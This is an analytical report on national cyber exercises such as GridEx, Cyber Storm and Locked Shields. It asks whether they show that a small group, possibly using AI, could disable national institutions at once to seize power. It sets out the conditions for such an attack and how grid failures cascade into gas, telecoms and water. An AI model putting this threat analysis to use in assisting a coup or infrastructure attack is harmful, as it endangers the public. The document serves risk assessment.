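# National cyber exercises as evidence about simultaneous attacks on infrastructure

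## What national cyber exercises are, and the claim they are asked to support

In a national cyber exercise, government agencies, infrastructure companies and armed forces practise responding to a large simulated attack on the computers that support essential services such as electricity, telephones, payments and hospitals. The exercises usually last a few days. In February 2006 the United States ran Cyber Storm I, which it describes as the first full-scale cyber exercise led by a government. The North American electricity industry and a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia have since started their own series of exercises.

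After an exercise, the organisers often publish an after-action report on what it showed and what should change. For example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* in 2024. The report is more than thirty pages long and ends with a list of participants and a summary of the exercise design.

Organisers of national cyber exercises write reports on them to help defenders improve. These reports are also some of the little public evidence on whether a small group could disable many national institutions at once on the day it tries to take power. No such attack is on the public record, so anyone estimating its chances has to reason from other evidence, and rehearsals of simultaneous attacks are an obvious candidate.

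### How an exercise runs

Every exercise starts from a scenario, the invented story of the attack. Infobae's *Funcionarios y técnicos de quince jurisdicciones ensayaron cómo combatir un ciberataque* (2026) describes one from Argentina in unusual detail. The organisers made up a province called Valle Austral, with 640,000 inhabitants and a six-person technology office that runs the whole executive branch from a single data centre. An intruder moves quietly through the network, then steals and locks the province's data and demands a ransom within 72 hours. Forty-one officials and technicians from fifteen real jurisdictions had to respond.

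The players learned of the attack through injects, which are messages from the organisers about events in the scenario. For example, a resident posted online that a government system was behaving oddly, a court technician's fault ticket came back marked "resolved", and the governor wanted a public statement before noon on what was also payday. After each batch of injects, the players had to decide who had the authority to declare an incident, who would talk to the press, and what to restore first when the courts and the police had both lost their files.

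Exercise control, a group separate from the players, releases the injects, keeps the story consistent and plays the part of anyone who is not in the room. In a big exercise this group is large. About one hundred planners gathered at CISA's headquarters for Cyber Storm IX in 2024, according to CISA's *Prepared Together*. Evaluators record what people do during the exercise, and the after-action report draws on their notes.

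In the scenario, the first three stages of the attack on Valle Austral set off no alarm. This is a scripted outcome, so it is not evidence about how well any real province watches its network. A measured outcome is a result that the script left open.

### Tabletop, distributed play and live fire

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which leaders say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, and nobody attacks a system. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 tabletop in which members of the US Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. Tabletops need little equipment, and CISA keeps a library of packages with template objectives, scenarios and discussion questions that organisations can adapt.

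In distributed play, staff respond to simulated events from their normal workplaces, and each organisation runs its own version of the exercise. Players carry out their procedures instead of discussing them, so they make the calls, write the notices and ask other organisations for help. Cyber Storm VIII worked this way in March 2022. CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After Action Report* (2023) classes it as an "operations-based functional exercise" in which players dealt with simulated attacks on their own organisations while sharing information with others that also had problems.

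In a live-fire exercise, a human red team attacks computers that a human blue team defends, on a purpose-built network called a cyber range. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) followed the Irish players in one such exercise, NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026. Some 1,800 people took part over seven days, most of them connecting from their home countries to a range in Tallinn, Estonia. Planners wrote broad storylines, and each country adapted them to its own infrastructure. A red team of NATO hackers then tried to steal classified data, cripple a virtual energy grid and interfere with satellite communications. The storyline fixed the attackers' targets, but the outcome depended on how well the defenders did. A map at the exercise showed a green spot for a team that had kept its grid running and a red one for a team that had lost it.

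One event can combine these forms. In a live-fire exercise, lawyers and press officers may take part in a discussion while technicians defend the servers, so the phrase "the exercise showed" can refer to very different kinds of evidence, even within one report.

### GridEx, Cyber Storm and Locked Shields

GridEx is an electricity industry exercise that the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) has held every two years since 2011. E-ISAC is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grid. *Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that more than 370 organisations joined the eighth edition in November 2025, up from over 250 two years earlier. Part of the growth came from new, easier ways to join, and participation by small and medium-sized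 utilities rose by 70 percent. Gas, water and telecommunications companies also took part. The scenario combined cyber and physical threats, and participants tested their emergency plans against both.

Cyber Storm covers many industries at once. Congress mandated the series, and the Department of Homeland Security started it and now runs it through its agency CISA. CISA's *Cyber Storm* reports that the first edition involved over 115 organisations from government and four sectors (information technology, communications, energy and air transport). The exercise officially takes place every two years, though the fourth edition was a series of fifteen smaller exercises between 2011 and 2014. The subject changes each time. In 2020 players faced weaknesses in the core infrastructure of the internet, and in 2022 they faced an attack on industrial control systems and office networks. CISA's *Cyber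 Storm IX* reports that the ninth edition, in April 2024, had over 2,200 participants and three days of live play built around an attack on cloud services.

CISA scheduled a tenth Cyber Storm for autumn 2026. The agency said it expected 2,000 participants, compared with 500 in the first edition, and stressed that the exercise never touches live systems (HSToday, *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, 2026).

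Locked Shields is the live-fire exercise of the three. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited institute in Tallinn, says it has organised the exercise every year since 2010. The 2026 edition brought together more than 4,000 people from 41 nations, according to the centre's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). They formed sixteen teams, each playing a rapid reaction force sent to help an invented ally, Berylia. Over two days, the teams had to defend simulated national infrastructure, including power grids, 5G networks and, for the first time, an election system, against roughly 8,000 attacks in real time. They also had to handle legal questions, digital forensics and public communication.

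The headline sizes are hard to compare because GridEx counts organisations and Locked Shields counts people. GridEx also counts a company that sends two staff to follow along the same as a utility that involves its whole control room. A large number shows that many institutions took an interest, but it is little evidence of how hard the exercise tested them.

### The seizure-day claim

A seizure-day attack is a cyber operation meant to disable many national institutions at one chosen time, so that a small group can take power while those institutions are down. The seizure-day claim is that such an attack could succeed. It belongs to a wider argument about AI and coups, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out in *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025). A person could accept the wider argument and still doubt this claim, because such an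 attack is only one way to seize power.

A conventional coup needs soldiers outside the ministries, someone at the broadcaster, and officers who will refuse orders or decline to intervene. A group too small to supply these people might hope to disable the ministries, the police and the telephone network with software instead, and to have AI systems do the skilled preparation that once took a large organisation.

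Exercises can look like support for this claim because their scenarios have long included simultaneous attacks. In Cyber Storm II, held in March 2008, players had to gauge the knock-on effects of a coordinated attack lasting several days on the chemical industry, information technology, communications, and rail and pipeline transport. But the purpose was training. The four stated objectives of Cyber Storm IX were to examine national plans and policies, explore who is responsible for what, strengthen information sharing, and foster partnerships between government and industry. They did not include estimating the odds that an attacker would succeed.

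The adversaries differ too. In the exercises above, they want ransom, stolen data, sabotage or an advantage in a war, and none is trying to replace the government. Exercise designers also haven't settled how to treat AI. The war game that DiMolfetta covered featured AI-enabled attacks, while The Irish Times found AI "oddly peripheral to the action" at Cyber Coalition a few months later.

For the seizure-day claim to be true, six conditions have to hold in the same operation.

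*Reach* is access to many organisations. The more those organisations share, the fewer separate break-ins an attacker needs. In Valle Austral, where one data centre serves the entire executive, a single intrusion would give an attacker considerable reach. It would give much less in a country whose ministries, police forces, grid operators and telephone companies run different systems under different management.

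*Concealment* means that nobody who could act on the discovery finds the attackers' access before the day of the attack. Real intruders have managed this at a single site. Kovacs mentions that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon breached a small public power utility in Massachusetts and stayed inside for 300 days. Plotters would have to stay hidden at many sites at once, some of them presumably better watched than a small utility, and a single discovery could start a search at all the others.

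*Timing* means that the effects begin at the same time or nearly so. If they are spread out, organisations not yet hit can see the first failures and disconnect or call in extra staff. Exercise control can make the effects simultaneous by releasing its injects at the same hour, but attackers would have to synchronise them across machines that other people own, maintain and sometimes replace.

*Spread* is the condition that enough services fail that the institutions able to resist, such as courts, legislatures, police and army commands, cannot function. This is a different test from how many households lose power. Some services may fail without being attacked directly. In a cascading failure, one system's failure causes failures in others that depend on it, as when a power cut outlasts a telephone mast's backup supply. In a common-mode failure, several systems fail at the same time because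 they share a component, supplier or design.

*Duration* means that the services stay down for as long as the plotters need. The outages must overlap until the new rulers have control; ten institutions each losing a day in turn would only be a nuisance. An institution counts as back once it can work by cruder means, such as radios, paper or messengers, even if its computers are still down.

*Advantage*, the easiest condition to forget, means that the disruption has to help the plotters more than it helps their opponents. A small group giving orders to a whole country needs telephones, broadcasting and electricity as much as the government it is replacing, and perhaps more, because officials who hear nothing may keep following their old instructions. But the disruption could equally keep the legitimate government from rallying support. Which effect is larger is an open question, and the answer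 depends more on politics than on computers.

The six are not independent, so the right way to combine them is as a chain, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have held:

P(all six) = P(reach) × P(concealment, given reach) × P(timing, given both) × …

Someone who gave each of the six links an 80 percent chance would get about 26 percent for the whole chain (0.8^6). The figures are only illustrative, but the conditions need to be considered together because meeting some makes others harder to meet. Each additional organisation the plotters enter extends their reach but gives another security team a chance to notice them. A wider and longer outage is harder for the plotters to avoid themselves, so it may reduce their advantage.

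Scenario writers tend to assume from the outset that the first three conditions are met, because if someone had caught the intruder months earlier, the 2,000 players would have no attack to respond to.

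## How an exercise turns a script into findings

After-action reports mix three kinds of outcome, often in the same paragraph. Scripted outcomes are those the scenario's writers built into it, and measured outcomes are those the script left open. Observed responses are what players said or did when faced with a scripted event.

Suppose the organisers of an exercise report that an attack blacked out three cities, and that the utilities needed six hours to reach the right federal official. The blackout is scripted, while the utilities' phone calls are observed responses. The six hours are a measured outcome if the callers were trying to find a real official, but if exercise control decided when the official would pick up, the delay is scripted too. A reader usually can't tell which from the report alone.

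For the seizure-day claim, only measured outcomes are direct evidence of whether an attack would work, while observed responses are evidence of how people would behave if it did.

### Objectives and the script

Planning begins with objectives. The general exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), calls for specific and measurable objectives. In FEMA's example, the staff of a fictional Central City must send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing about it. The outcome can be measured because the staff either meet the deadline or miss it.

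The objectives of national exercises can be much looser. GridEx III, in November 2015, involved more than 4,400 people from 364 organisations, and its first objective was to "exercise crisis response and recovery". NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx III Report* (2016) lists the organisers' measures of success, all marked "achieved". The organisers counted participants and the training credits staff earned, and asked people whether the scenario had given them a good opportunity to use their response plans.

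The "achieved" result does not show that the industry could recover from an attack, because the scenario left out black start (restarting a grid without drawing electricity from any grid still running) and the rest of the restoration process. NERC explained that including them would have kept some participants from staying fully engaged throughout, and that utilities drill restoration separately. This is a sensible choice for a training event.

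Next, the planners write a master scenario events list, a timeline of the scripted events and the actions they expect from players. According to HSEEP, the list makes sure that the events needed for the objectives happen. The GridEx III list had more than 80 injects, spread over four rounds of four hours each.

At this stage, the planners use their expert judgement about what attackers might plausibly do. The exercise leaves out the chance that the attackers fail, because malware counts as being in the control system as soon as an inject reports it.

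### Local changes and play

Each organisation can then adapt the script. In GridEx III, utilities could keep the standard scenario or substitute attacks on their own equipment, as long as the changes fit the common timeline. These adaptations add knowledge that central planners don't have, such as which substation a town depends on and whom its operators would call.

The local scripts also made the results harder to compare. Part of the E-ISAC's job is to notice when many utilities are seeing the same malware and to warn the others. NERC found that E-ISAC analysts could hardly do this in GridEx III, because most incidents were unique to one organisation and had no technical signs in common. A real attacker short of staff would probably reuse the same tools against many targets, leaving the shared traces that the local scripts had removed. Connecting the incidents may therefore have been harder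 in the exercise than it would be in a real attack.

According to the *CE26 Player Guide*, players in the European exercise Cyber Europe 2026 receive injects as emails about simulated incidents, while a website of invented news stories adds media pressure. The players' responses are real behaviour by the people who would handle a real attack, and they are the most valuable thing such an exercise produces.

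The exercise environment is less realistic. In GridEx III, exercise control played every organisation that didn't take part. Regional grid coordinators sent their messages through an email list because NERC didn't want to tie up the messaging system they use for live operations. NERC also simulated the federal emergency reporting form to keep exercise information out of reach of Freedom of Information requests. Both precautions make sense, but delays in these substitutes are poor evidence about delays in the real channels.

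The numbers of reported incidents can't be read as a measure of damage, because they combine what the planners scripted with what players chose to report. On the first day, NERC's monitoring staff received reports of 88 physical security events, 23 cyber incidents and 47 affected pieces of grid equipment. On the second day, they received reports of 18 physical security events, 8 cyber incidents and no affected equipment. The numbers fell even though the second day of the scenario brought copycat attacks and false rumours on social media, and operators were cutting off customers in rotation to keep the grid stable.

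### Observation and the survey

HSEEP describes trained evaluators who watch the players and fill in a guide for each objective. It also warns that watching many places at once takes a lot of people. Distributed play may involve hundreds of places. In its public report on GridEx VII, held in November 2023, the E-ISAC acknowledged that it could not observe play inside the participating organisations. It had to rely largely on what they chose to tell it afterwards.

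Only 82 of the 252 organisations, about a third, completed the survey. The best-known figure from that exercise, more than 15,000 players, is an extrapolation. Seventy organisations reported how many of their people had played, with an average of 61, and the figure presumably comes from multiplying that average by 252, which gives 15,372. That calculation attributes about 11,000 players to organisations that never gave a number. If the most enthusiastic organisations were more likely both to answer and to field large teams, the true total was lower.

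The same problem had arisen after GridEx III, when NERC received 25 reports of lessons learned, from 24 percent of the utilities that had actively played. Behr (2016) noted in *Grid attack exercise exposes threat-sharing issues* that NERC itself thought the number low. Most of the active utilities sent no report, although NERC had tried to encourage candour by telling them that it would not use their participation to check compliance with its rules and that it would share their lessons without naming them.

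It is hard to know which way this biases the findings, because utilities that did badly had a reason to keep quiet, and those that coped well and learned little had no great reason to write.

The survey questions lose information as well. After GridEx III, 62 percent of respondents said the exercise had met their expectations "very well" and the other 38 percent said "well". About 84 percent said it had let them exercise their cyber response plans well or very well. These answers show whether respondents found the exercise worthwhile. A utility whose response plan failed on the first day could honestly have given the exercise the highest rating, and perhaps should have, since it had learned the most.

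### Group review and the published report

Under HSEEP, evaluators draft the after-action report and the exercise director circulates it to the participating organisations, whose senior leaders "review and confirm" the findings. Everyone then meets to reach a final consensus on what went well, what needs improvement and who will fix it. The review corrects mistakes, because the people in that meeting know things the evaluators missed, but it also gives each organisation a say over findings about itself. A finding that nobody minds, for example that communication should improve, will pass more easily than one that embarrasses one of the organisations.

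Under the doctrine, evaluators should also avoid attributing what they see to particular people or organizations, and American exercise plans commonly promise a "no-fault" setting. There is a strong case for this, because people who expect blame will stick to safe answers, and then the exercise finds nothing. But it also means that outside readers don't learn who failed or how many did. NERC wrote that lessons from "some organizations" showed their everyday communication arrangements would be insufficient in such an attack. That could mean three utilities or most of the 25 that reported, which would lead to very different estimates of how widely an attack would spread.

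Publication also removes detail. GridEx III was closed to the public, and NERC released only an unclassified summary. Leaving out details of particular weaknesses is reasonable because they would help attackers, but their absence from a public report is not evidence that the players found none.

The resulting findings can be surprisingly thin. NERC's report makes seven observations about the distributed play in GridEx III. Three are about the exercise itself (its software, planning timetable and survey), and a fourth is mostly about how well the scenario had involved grid operators. NERC explained that so much of the material was about running the exercise because few organisations had shared their lessons.

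### Two events, from script to recommendation

In GridEx VII (ASIS International, 2024), players faced several kinds of threat over an extended period. The scenario included an explosion at a telecommunications facility. The explosion is a scripted outcome, and so is any loss of telephone or data service that the planners attached to it. The steps utility staff then took to stay in touch with their control rooms and the government are an observed response. The E-ISAC could not watch those steps inside the organisations, so its evidence was largely the players' own accounts.

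The NERC website describes the resulting public report as a set of lessons learned and recommendations. The recommendations are further removed from the event because they are the organisers' judgement about what participants' accounts mean for future planning. The report can include a measured outcome only if somebody actually tried something, such as making a call on a satellite phone to see whether it went through. Otherwise, the exercise can show how far utilities' plans depend on the public telephone network, but not how easily an attacker could bring that network down.

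GridEx III contains a better case. The E-ISAC had built a copy of its information-sharing website, and players used it during the exercise. The attacks they wrote about were scripted and their posts were observed responses, but nobody had scripted what happened to the posts. Participants complained that important information was "quickly buried", and it became hard to draw attention to anything urgent. That is a measured outcome, and because the copy had the same functions as the real site, the real site very likely had the same fault. NERC recommended making the site searchable in real time and better suited to urgent messages.

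Even here the measurement was rough, because NERC published complaints but no timings. Behr described so many distress calls that the site could not keep up, yet NERC counted only 52 discussion posts and requests for information. If that was close to all the traffic, the problem was more how the site displayed messages than how many it could hold, and it would be fairly cheap to fix.

### Scenarios designed to overwhelm

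NERC wrote that the GridEx III scenario was "designed to overwhelm even the most prepared organizations". Matt Duncan, a NERC official, used almost the same words before the 2019 edition, and CyberScoop's *‘GridEx’ offers stiff security test for an industry that welcomes the challenge* added that utilities "are not necessarily supposed to pass the test". Manny Cancel of the E-ISAC said of GridEx VII, "We actually do try to break the grid." He told ASIS International that this was how to get at the hard questions about communication and response.

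Planners keep adding trouble to the scenario until organisations can't cope. This is easy to defend as training, because players who cope comfortably learn little and a plan's weak points tend to appear only under strain. But it also settles the outcome in advance, which makes the exercise poor evidence about whether such attacks are feasible. The grid in the scenario would fail whether the real one is fragile or sturdy, so its failure can hardly change anyone's estimate of which it is.

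An overwhelming scenario could still be informative if evaluators recorded how severe the attack was when each organisation stopped coping. NERC's GridEx III report gives no such breaking point for any organisation, and because so many utilities wrote their own attacks, it would be hard to say how severe each one was.

The organisers reply that exercises are meant to train people and improve plans, not to estimate risk. NERC describes GridEx as a forum for organisations to practise response and recovery. Bill Lawrence, then an associate director at the E-ISAC, told Behr that GridEx III was not a penetration test of utilities' defences and that nothing in it pointed to a widespread cyber vulnerability.

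This answer is right, but an exercise that never tested a utility's defences can't show whether they are weak or sound, so Lawrence's second remark is less reassuring than it seems. The answer also conflicts slightly with HSEEP's aim that exercises should "assess and validate" capabilities as well as familiarise people with their roles. If organisers claim to have validated a capability, it is fair to ask what they measured.

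### Attempts to make results comparable

Officials have started to ask for stronger evidence. In September 2026 Matthew Rogers, an industrial control specialist at CISA, warned operators that small, isolated tests can make a recovery plan look sound, and that until they try it on the whole system "you just don't know" (MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*). The following month CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said he wanted "measurable, demonstrable" accountability for keeping essential services running, and announced a new tabletop programme as one of the tools for this (MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*). A tabletop can show whether managers know what they would disconnect and who would decide, but not whether the service would survive the disconnection, so by Rogers's standard it could only be a first step.

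A methodology from ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives planners a common process and templates, and includes an annex on getting from objectives to capabilities. Shared templates make two exercises more likely to record the same kinds of things, but they don't by themselves make a good result in one equal to a good result in the other.

In an October 2026 FedScoop commentary, *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, Kathy Hsu argues that agencies and infrastructure operators should agree on what counts as success before an exercise starts. At present, she points out, one team may count an alert as a success while another insists on containing the intruder. In her example, an analyst spots an intruder using stolen credentials but can't tell who has the authority to shut off the account, and the federal partner receives a warning with too little technical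 detail to use. Only the team that counts alerts would call this a success.

Hsu proposes that partners record how long each decision took, whether containment stopped the intruder, how containment affected the service, and whether other organisations received evidence they could use. Their reports would state which systems they tested, when, and what they left out. After fixing a weakness, they would run the same test again, because a closed repair ticket doesn't prove that the weakness is gone.

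Most of these items are measured outcomes, so reports written this way would be far more useful to outsiders than a survey of whether expectations were met. A list of what an exercise left out would also have prevented the confusion over "recovery" in GridEx III. But this is one commentator's suggestion, and no agency has adopted it as policy. It also leaves each partnership to set its own criteria. A utility and its federal contacts could track their progress from year to year, but a researcher comparing them with a hospital network or a telephone company would be comparing results from different tests.

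## How failures spread from the power grid to other services

The seizure-day claim relies heavily on cascading failures. A small group is unlikely to break into every ministry, court and police force in a country. But if it could black out a large area, telephones, water and payments might fail there without being attacked, and the group would cause much of the disruption it needs by breaking into far fewer systems. GridEx is one of the few public sources on how this might happen, because its recent scenarios include gas and telecommunications failures.

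### How the services depend on each other

Power stations have to produce electricity at almost the moment someone uses it, so grid operators constantly adjust supply to match demand. They rely on telemetry, a stream of measurements from substations and power stations, and on voice links to staff elsewhere. The SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects the measurements and sends commands back.

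Losing SCADA does not by itself cut anyone's power. Equipment keeps running as before, and automatic protection still disconnects a faulty line. But operators can no longer see that one line has failed and its neighbour is overloaded, so a second fault that they would normally have prevented can cause an outage.

Gas and electricity supplies depend on each other. Many power stations burn gas as it arrives by pipeline and store little or none on site. Some of the compressors that push gas through the pipelines run on electric motors, and the plants that clean the gas beforehand also need electricity. A power cut at these sites therefore reduces the gas supply, gas-fired stations slow down or stop, and the power shortage grows. When power is short, grid operators cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid, which is called load shedding. This can make the shortage worse if one of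 those customers turns out to be a compressor station.

Telecommunications mostly affect how long a power outage lasts. When the power fails, telephone exchanges and mobile masts switch to batteries or diesel generators. Once those run out, repair crews lose the phones they use to report damage and to confirm that a line is dead before anyone touches it. Repairs slow down, so both the power and the phones stay off for longer. Many utilities keep their own radio systems as a fallback.

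Water companies need electricity to pump and treat water, and telemetry to run remote pumping stations. Many power stations in turn need water for cooling.

Whether a failure spreads along any of these routes depends on backup power. If the power is off for D hours and a service has B hours of backup, the service is down for about D − B hours, or not at all if B is larger. In a 12-hour power cut, a phone mast with a two-hour battery is down for ten hours, and a telephone exchange with eight hours of fuel is down for four. A police headquarters with two days of diesel keeps working throughout.

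These figures are invented, but the pattern is a problem for plotters, who need everything down at once. In a cascade, services fail one after another as their backups run out, so more services fail, but less simultaneously. The institutions that plotters most need to silence probably also have the most backup fuel.

### GridEx VI: the western grid splits in two

In the scenario for GridEx VI, held in November 2021, the Western Interconnection splits in two. This is the single synchronised grid that serves the western United States and western Canada. After the split, each half has to balance its own supply and demand, and a half that had been importing power is suddenly short of it.

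Trouble in the natural gas system then contributes to widespread outages. The planners, quoted by HSToday, say the affected customers include "defense-critical facilities". Later the same day, telecommunications disruptions slow efforts to restore power and complicate coordination with the government. Wind farms develop widespread control problems. From two weeks onwards, the western grid is whole again and the cyberattacks have stopped, but there is little spare capacity.

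The exercise planners script all of this. They know the industry well, so their script is reasonable evidence that the dependencies exist, but engineers already knew about them. The script is not evidence of how likely each failure is to cause the next.

A script can leave the cause of a failure open, as the telecommunications disruption shows. Telephones might fail late in the day because their batteries have run out, or because the adversary has also attacked the telephone companies. Players would respond in much the same way to either. Real attackers would need only the blackout to cause the first, but they would need access to another set of companies to cause the second. The wind farms' problems look more like a common-mode failure, since many turbines share a design or control software. To cause that, attackers would need to get into whatever the turbines have in common.

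The distributed play began earlier in the story, with the adversaries carrying out aggressive cyber and physical reconnaissance. In a real attack, that reconnaissance would give defenders a chance to catch them.

### GridEx VII: the links between control centres fail

Neighbouring control centres constantly exchange data on how much power is flowing between them. In the GridEx VII scenario of November 2023, they lost these data links. The scenario also included attacks on substations. Gas hubs, where several pipelines meet, lost power, which set off the loop between gas and electricity.

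The scenario also suspended the electricity market systems. In much of North America, a regional operator runs software that, every few minutes, selects which power stations should run and sets what they earn. The operator can keep the power on without this software by instructing power stations directly. But the stations' owners then have to buy fuel without knowing what they will be paid for the electricity, which becomes a bigger problem the longer the suspension lasts.

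Participants doubted whether the data links between control centres could survive a common-mode failure. This is the three exercises' most useful finding about how failures spread, because the planners could not have scripted it.

A simple calculation shows why the doubt matters. Suppose a control centre has two links, and each is down 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down only 0.01 percent of the time (0.01²). Now suppose both also run through the same building, which is out of action 0.5 percent of the time. The chance of having neither link is then

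0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0051

or about 0.51 percent, some fifty times higher. These numbers are only illustrative, and they describe accidents. An attacker would search for the shared building instead of waiting for it to fail.

The participants' doubt is an informed but untested opinion, because nobody disabled a link to see whether the backup took over. Utilities also lease many of their circuits from telephone companies and may not know exactly where the cables run, so the backups could be better or worse than they think.

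Control systems and communications also fail without an attacker. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announces one write-up about a SCADA failover (a switch from the main system to its backup) and another about a loss of telecommunications that NERC attributes to poor oversight of a contractor. These failures make the doubt more credible, but a contractor's mistake is very different from an attacker cutting every link on a chosen morning.

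The trade news site Daily Energy Insider reported that the recommendations from the GridEx VII executive tabletop included ways to keep voice and data communications running and better arrangements for long market disruptions. Manny Cancel of the E-ISAC said that several companies had already begun to carry out some of them. If those companies have since added communications links that share no infrastructure with the old ones, the doubt participants expressed in 2023 is partly out of date. Outsiders can't check this, and a utility would be unwise to publish the details.

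### GridEx VIII: drones in a heat wave

The next edition ran on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop exercise the following day (American Public Power Association, 2025). The planners invented a host nation for a big sporting event and added a heat wave. In their scenario, a hostile state called Crimsonia released malware, spread false information and coordinated physical attacks. In *Controlled chaos*, Fladhammer (2025) links the storyline to the then-upcoming World Cup in North America.

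In one part of the scenario, several drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power station, as Utility Dive reported from NERC's account of the exercise. SkySafe's *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026) adds that the drones contributed to load shedding and that the scenario included telecommunications disruptions.

A heat wave makes any attack on the grid more damaging. Air conditioning pushes up demand while hot lines and transformers can carry less, so the grid has less spare capacity when something fails. That capacity may be shrinking on ordinary days too. NERC's chief executive, James Robb, told a House subcommittee that demand was growing faster than supply and that the continent risked more frequent and more serious long disruptions (*Testimony of James B. Robb*, 2026). He called this imbalance the central challenge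 for the grid's reliability, though he said many measures of day-to-day operation were strong.

The exercise's planners could write a heat wave into the scenario for the day of the attack. Real attackers could only wait for one, but they would have to keep their access hidden in the meantime, and the weather might not suit their political timetable.

The planners wrote the drones and their effects into the script, so the exercise does not support the claim by SkySafe, which sells drone detection, that it "showed that drones can be used to coordinate attacks" on infrastructure around the world.

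Participants' comments about drones are better evidence. They complained that government agencies give different guidance on which laws apply and which detection equipment they may use. Kimberly Mielcarek, a NERC vice president, told Utility Dive that the Federal Aviation Administration treats drones like any other aircraft, so utilities are reluctant to interfere with one in flight and in practice can act only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". Anyone can check these comments against the law, so their value as evidence doesn't depend on the scenario being realistic. A drone company executive told Utility Dive that the defence act signed in December 2025 has since expanded the powers of state and local police to deal with drones.

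NERC released its lessons-learned report on 2 March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. One recommendation concerns military installations, which are among the institutions that might resist a coup. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reports that NERC wants American and Canadian installations to work with industry on a shared understanding of how much reliable electricity their critical infrastructure needs. The recommendation suggests that utilities and bases do not yet have that understanding.

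It is uncertain how well military commands would function in a long blackout. The GridEx VI script cut the power to defence-critical facilities, but losing mains power would not necessarily stop a command from functioning. A base may have generators, fuel and its own radios, and a headquarters needs much less electricity than the base around it.

### One utility's version

Fladhammer describes the experience of GridEx VIII at Minnkota, an electricity cooperative with equipment in North Dakota and Minnesota. Its planners started work in January, ten months before the exercise, and asked subject experts to fit the national scenario to Minnkota's equipment. More than 100 people took part, including about 30 from the smaller cooperatives that Minnkota supplies.

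In the exercise, malware spread, communications faltered, false information circulated, and vandals attacked power infrastructure with chainsaws, all in quick succession. The chainsaw attacks may be the most realistic part, since some participants had already experienced similar ones.

Tommy Houdek of Wild Rice Electric, one of the smaller cooperatives, said that having few channels to work with had forced them to think creatively. Scripts about cascades tend to leave out such efforts by staff to work around a failure. Fladhammer doesn't say which workarounds they found or whether those would have carried enough traffic.

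Players wrote their lessons on more than 80 "Aha!" cards. Theresa Allard, who helped to organise the exercise, said many of the improvements were very achievable. Her examples included documentation, coordination and clearer criteria, but none concerned how far a power failure would spread.

Some utilities connect the exercise to a simulator. Jesse Sythe, who now manages GridEx at the E-ISAC, ran earlier editions at the Connecticut control centre of the utility Eversource, where he built "full-fidelity simulator scenarios", according to Gate 15's *E-ISAC’s Jesse Sythe on GridEx, Resilience, Fromage, and MTV!* (2026). In a simulator, operators' decisions change what happens next, so whether the simulated grid holds may depend on how quickly they shed load.

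Using a simulator replaces part of the script with measured outcomes, so simulator results are some of the most informative that GridEx could produce. They would be even more useful if utilities published them without the sensitive details, for example by reporting how often operators kept the grid running under a standard set of faults. But a power simulator typically models only the grid, so someone would still have to decide how long the gas pressure holds or when the phone batteries run out.

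### Physical attacks in the scenarios

GridEx scenarios include physical attacks, whereas a seizure-day attack would be purely cyber. On the first day of GridEx III, reports of physical events outnumbered reports of cyber incidents by almost four to one. Daily Energy Insider reported that GridEx IV, in 2017, also combined simulated cyber and physical attacks. Later scenarios include substation attacks, an explosion at a telecommunications facility, and drones.

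Physical attacks can destroy heavy equipment, which software may not be able to do, and replacing that equipment takes far longer than reloading a computer. But physical attacks also need people or machines at each site. A group too small to put soldiers outside government ministries would struggle to send saboteurs to dozens of substations, and each extra recruit is another person who might reveal the plan.

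If an exercise scenario combines malware with explosions and leaves millions of people without power, nobody can say how many the malware alone would have cut off, because the planners had no need to work it out. The blackout should therefore count as almost no evidence that a cyberattack alone could cause one.

The exercises mix physical attacks with cyberattacks because they are meant to train the whole company, including security guards and line crews as well as computer staff. The mixture is therefore not evidence that the planners think cyberattacks are too weak on their own.

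A few people with cheap drones could threaten more sites than the same people on foot, so plotters who used drones would need fewer recruits. But the operation would no longer be cyber-only. The group would have to buy the drones, move them near its targets and fly them, and the police could discover any of this through ordinary investigation.

Liberty Eclipse is closer to the cyber-only case. In this annual exercise, sponsored by the US Department of Energy and held on Plum Island, off the New York coast, utility staff defend systems that closely resemble their own. Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid* traces the exercise to a 2018 project on the military's reliance on the commercial grid, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A red team uses current threat intelligence to prepare the attacks months in advance.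 They range from noisy, low-skilled intrusions to a stealthy break-in that produces "engineered effects", meaning the attackers plan what will happen to the physical equipment.

Liberty Eclipse can show whether software alone can disrupt electricity or gas equipment, but an exercise on an 840-acre island can't show whether the disruption would spread across a continent with thousands of different machines and owners. Although GridEx is much broader, its authors decide what effects the attacks have. Showing that a cyberattack alone could cause failures to spread across many sectors would require broad coverage and tested effects, which neither exercise combines.

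### The missing gas and water companies

The services that depend on the power grid have often been absent from these exercises. No company that deals only in gas or only in water registered for GridEx VII, even though the scenario cut off power to gas hubs. In the E-ISAC's survey afterwards, only 7 percent of respondents had coordinated with outside water utilities, or about six organisations if all 82 that filled in the survey answered the question.

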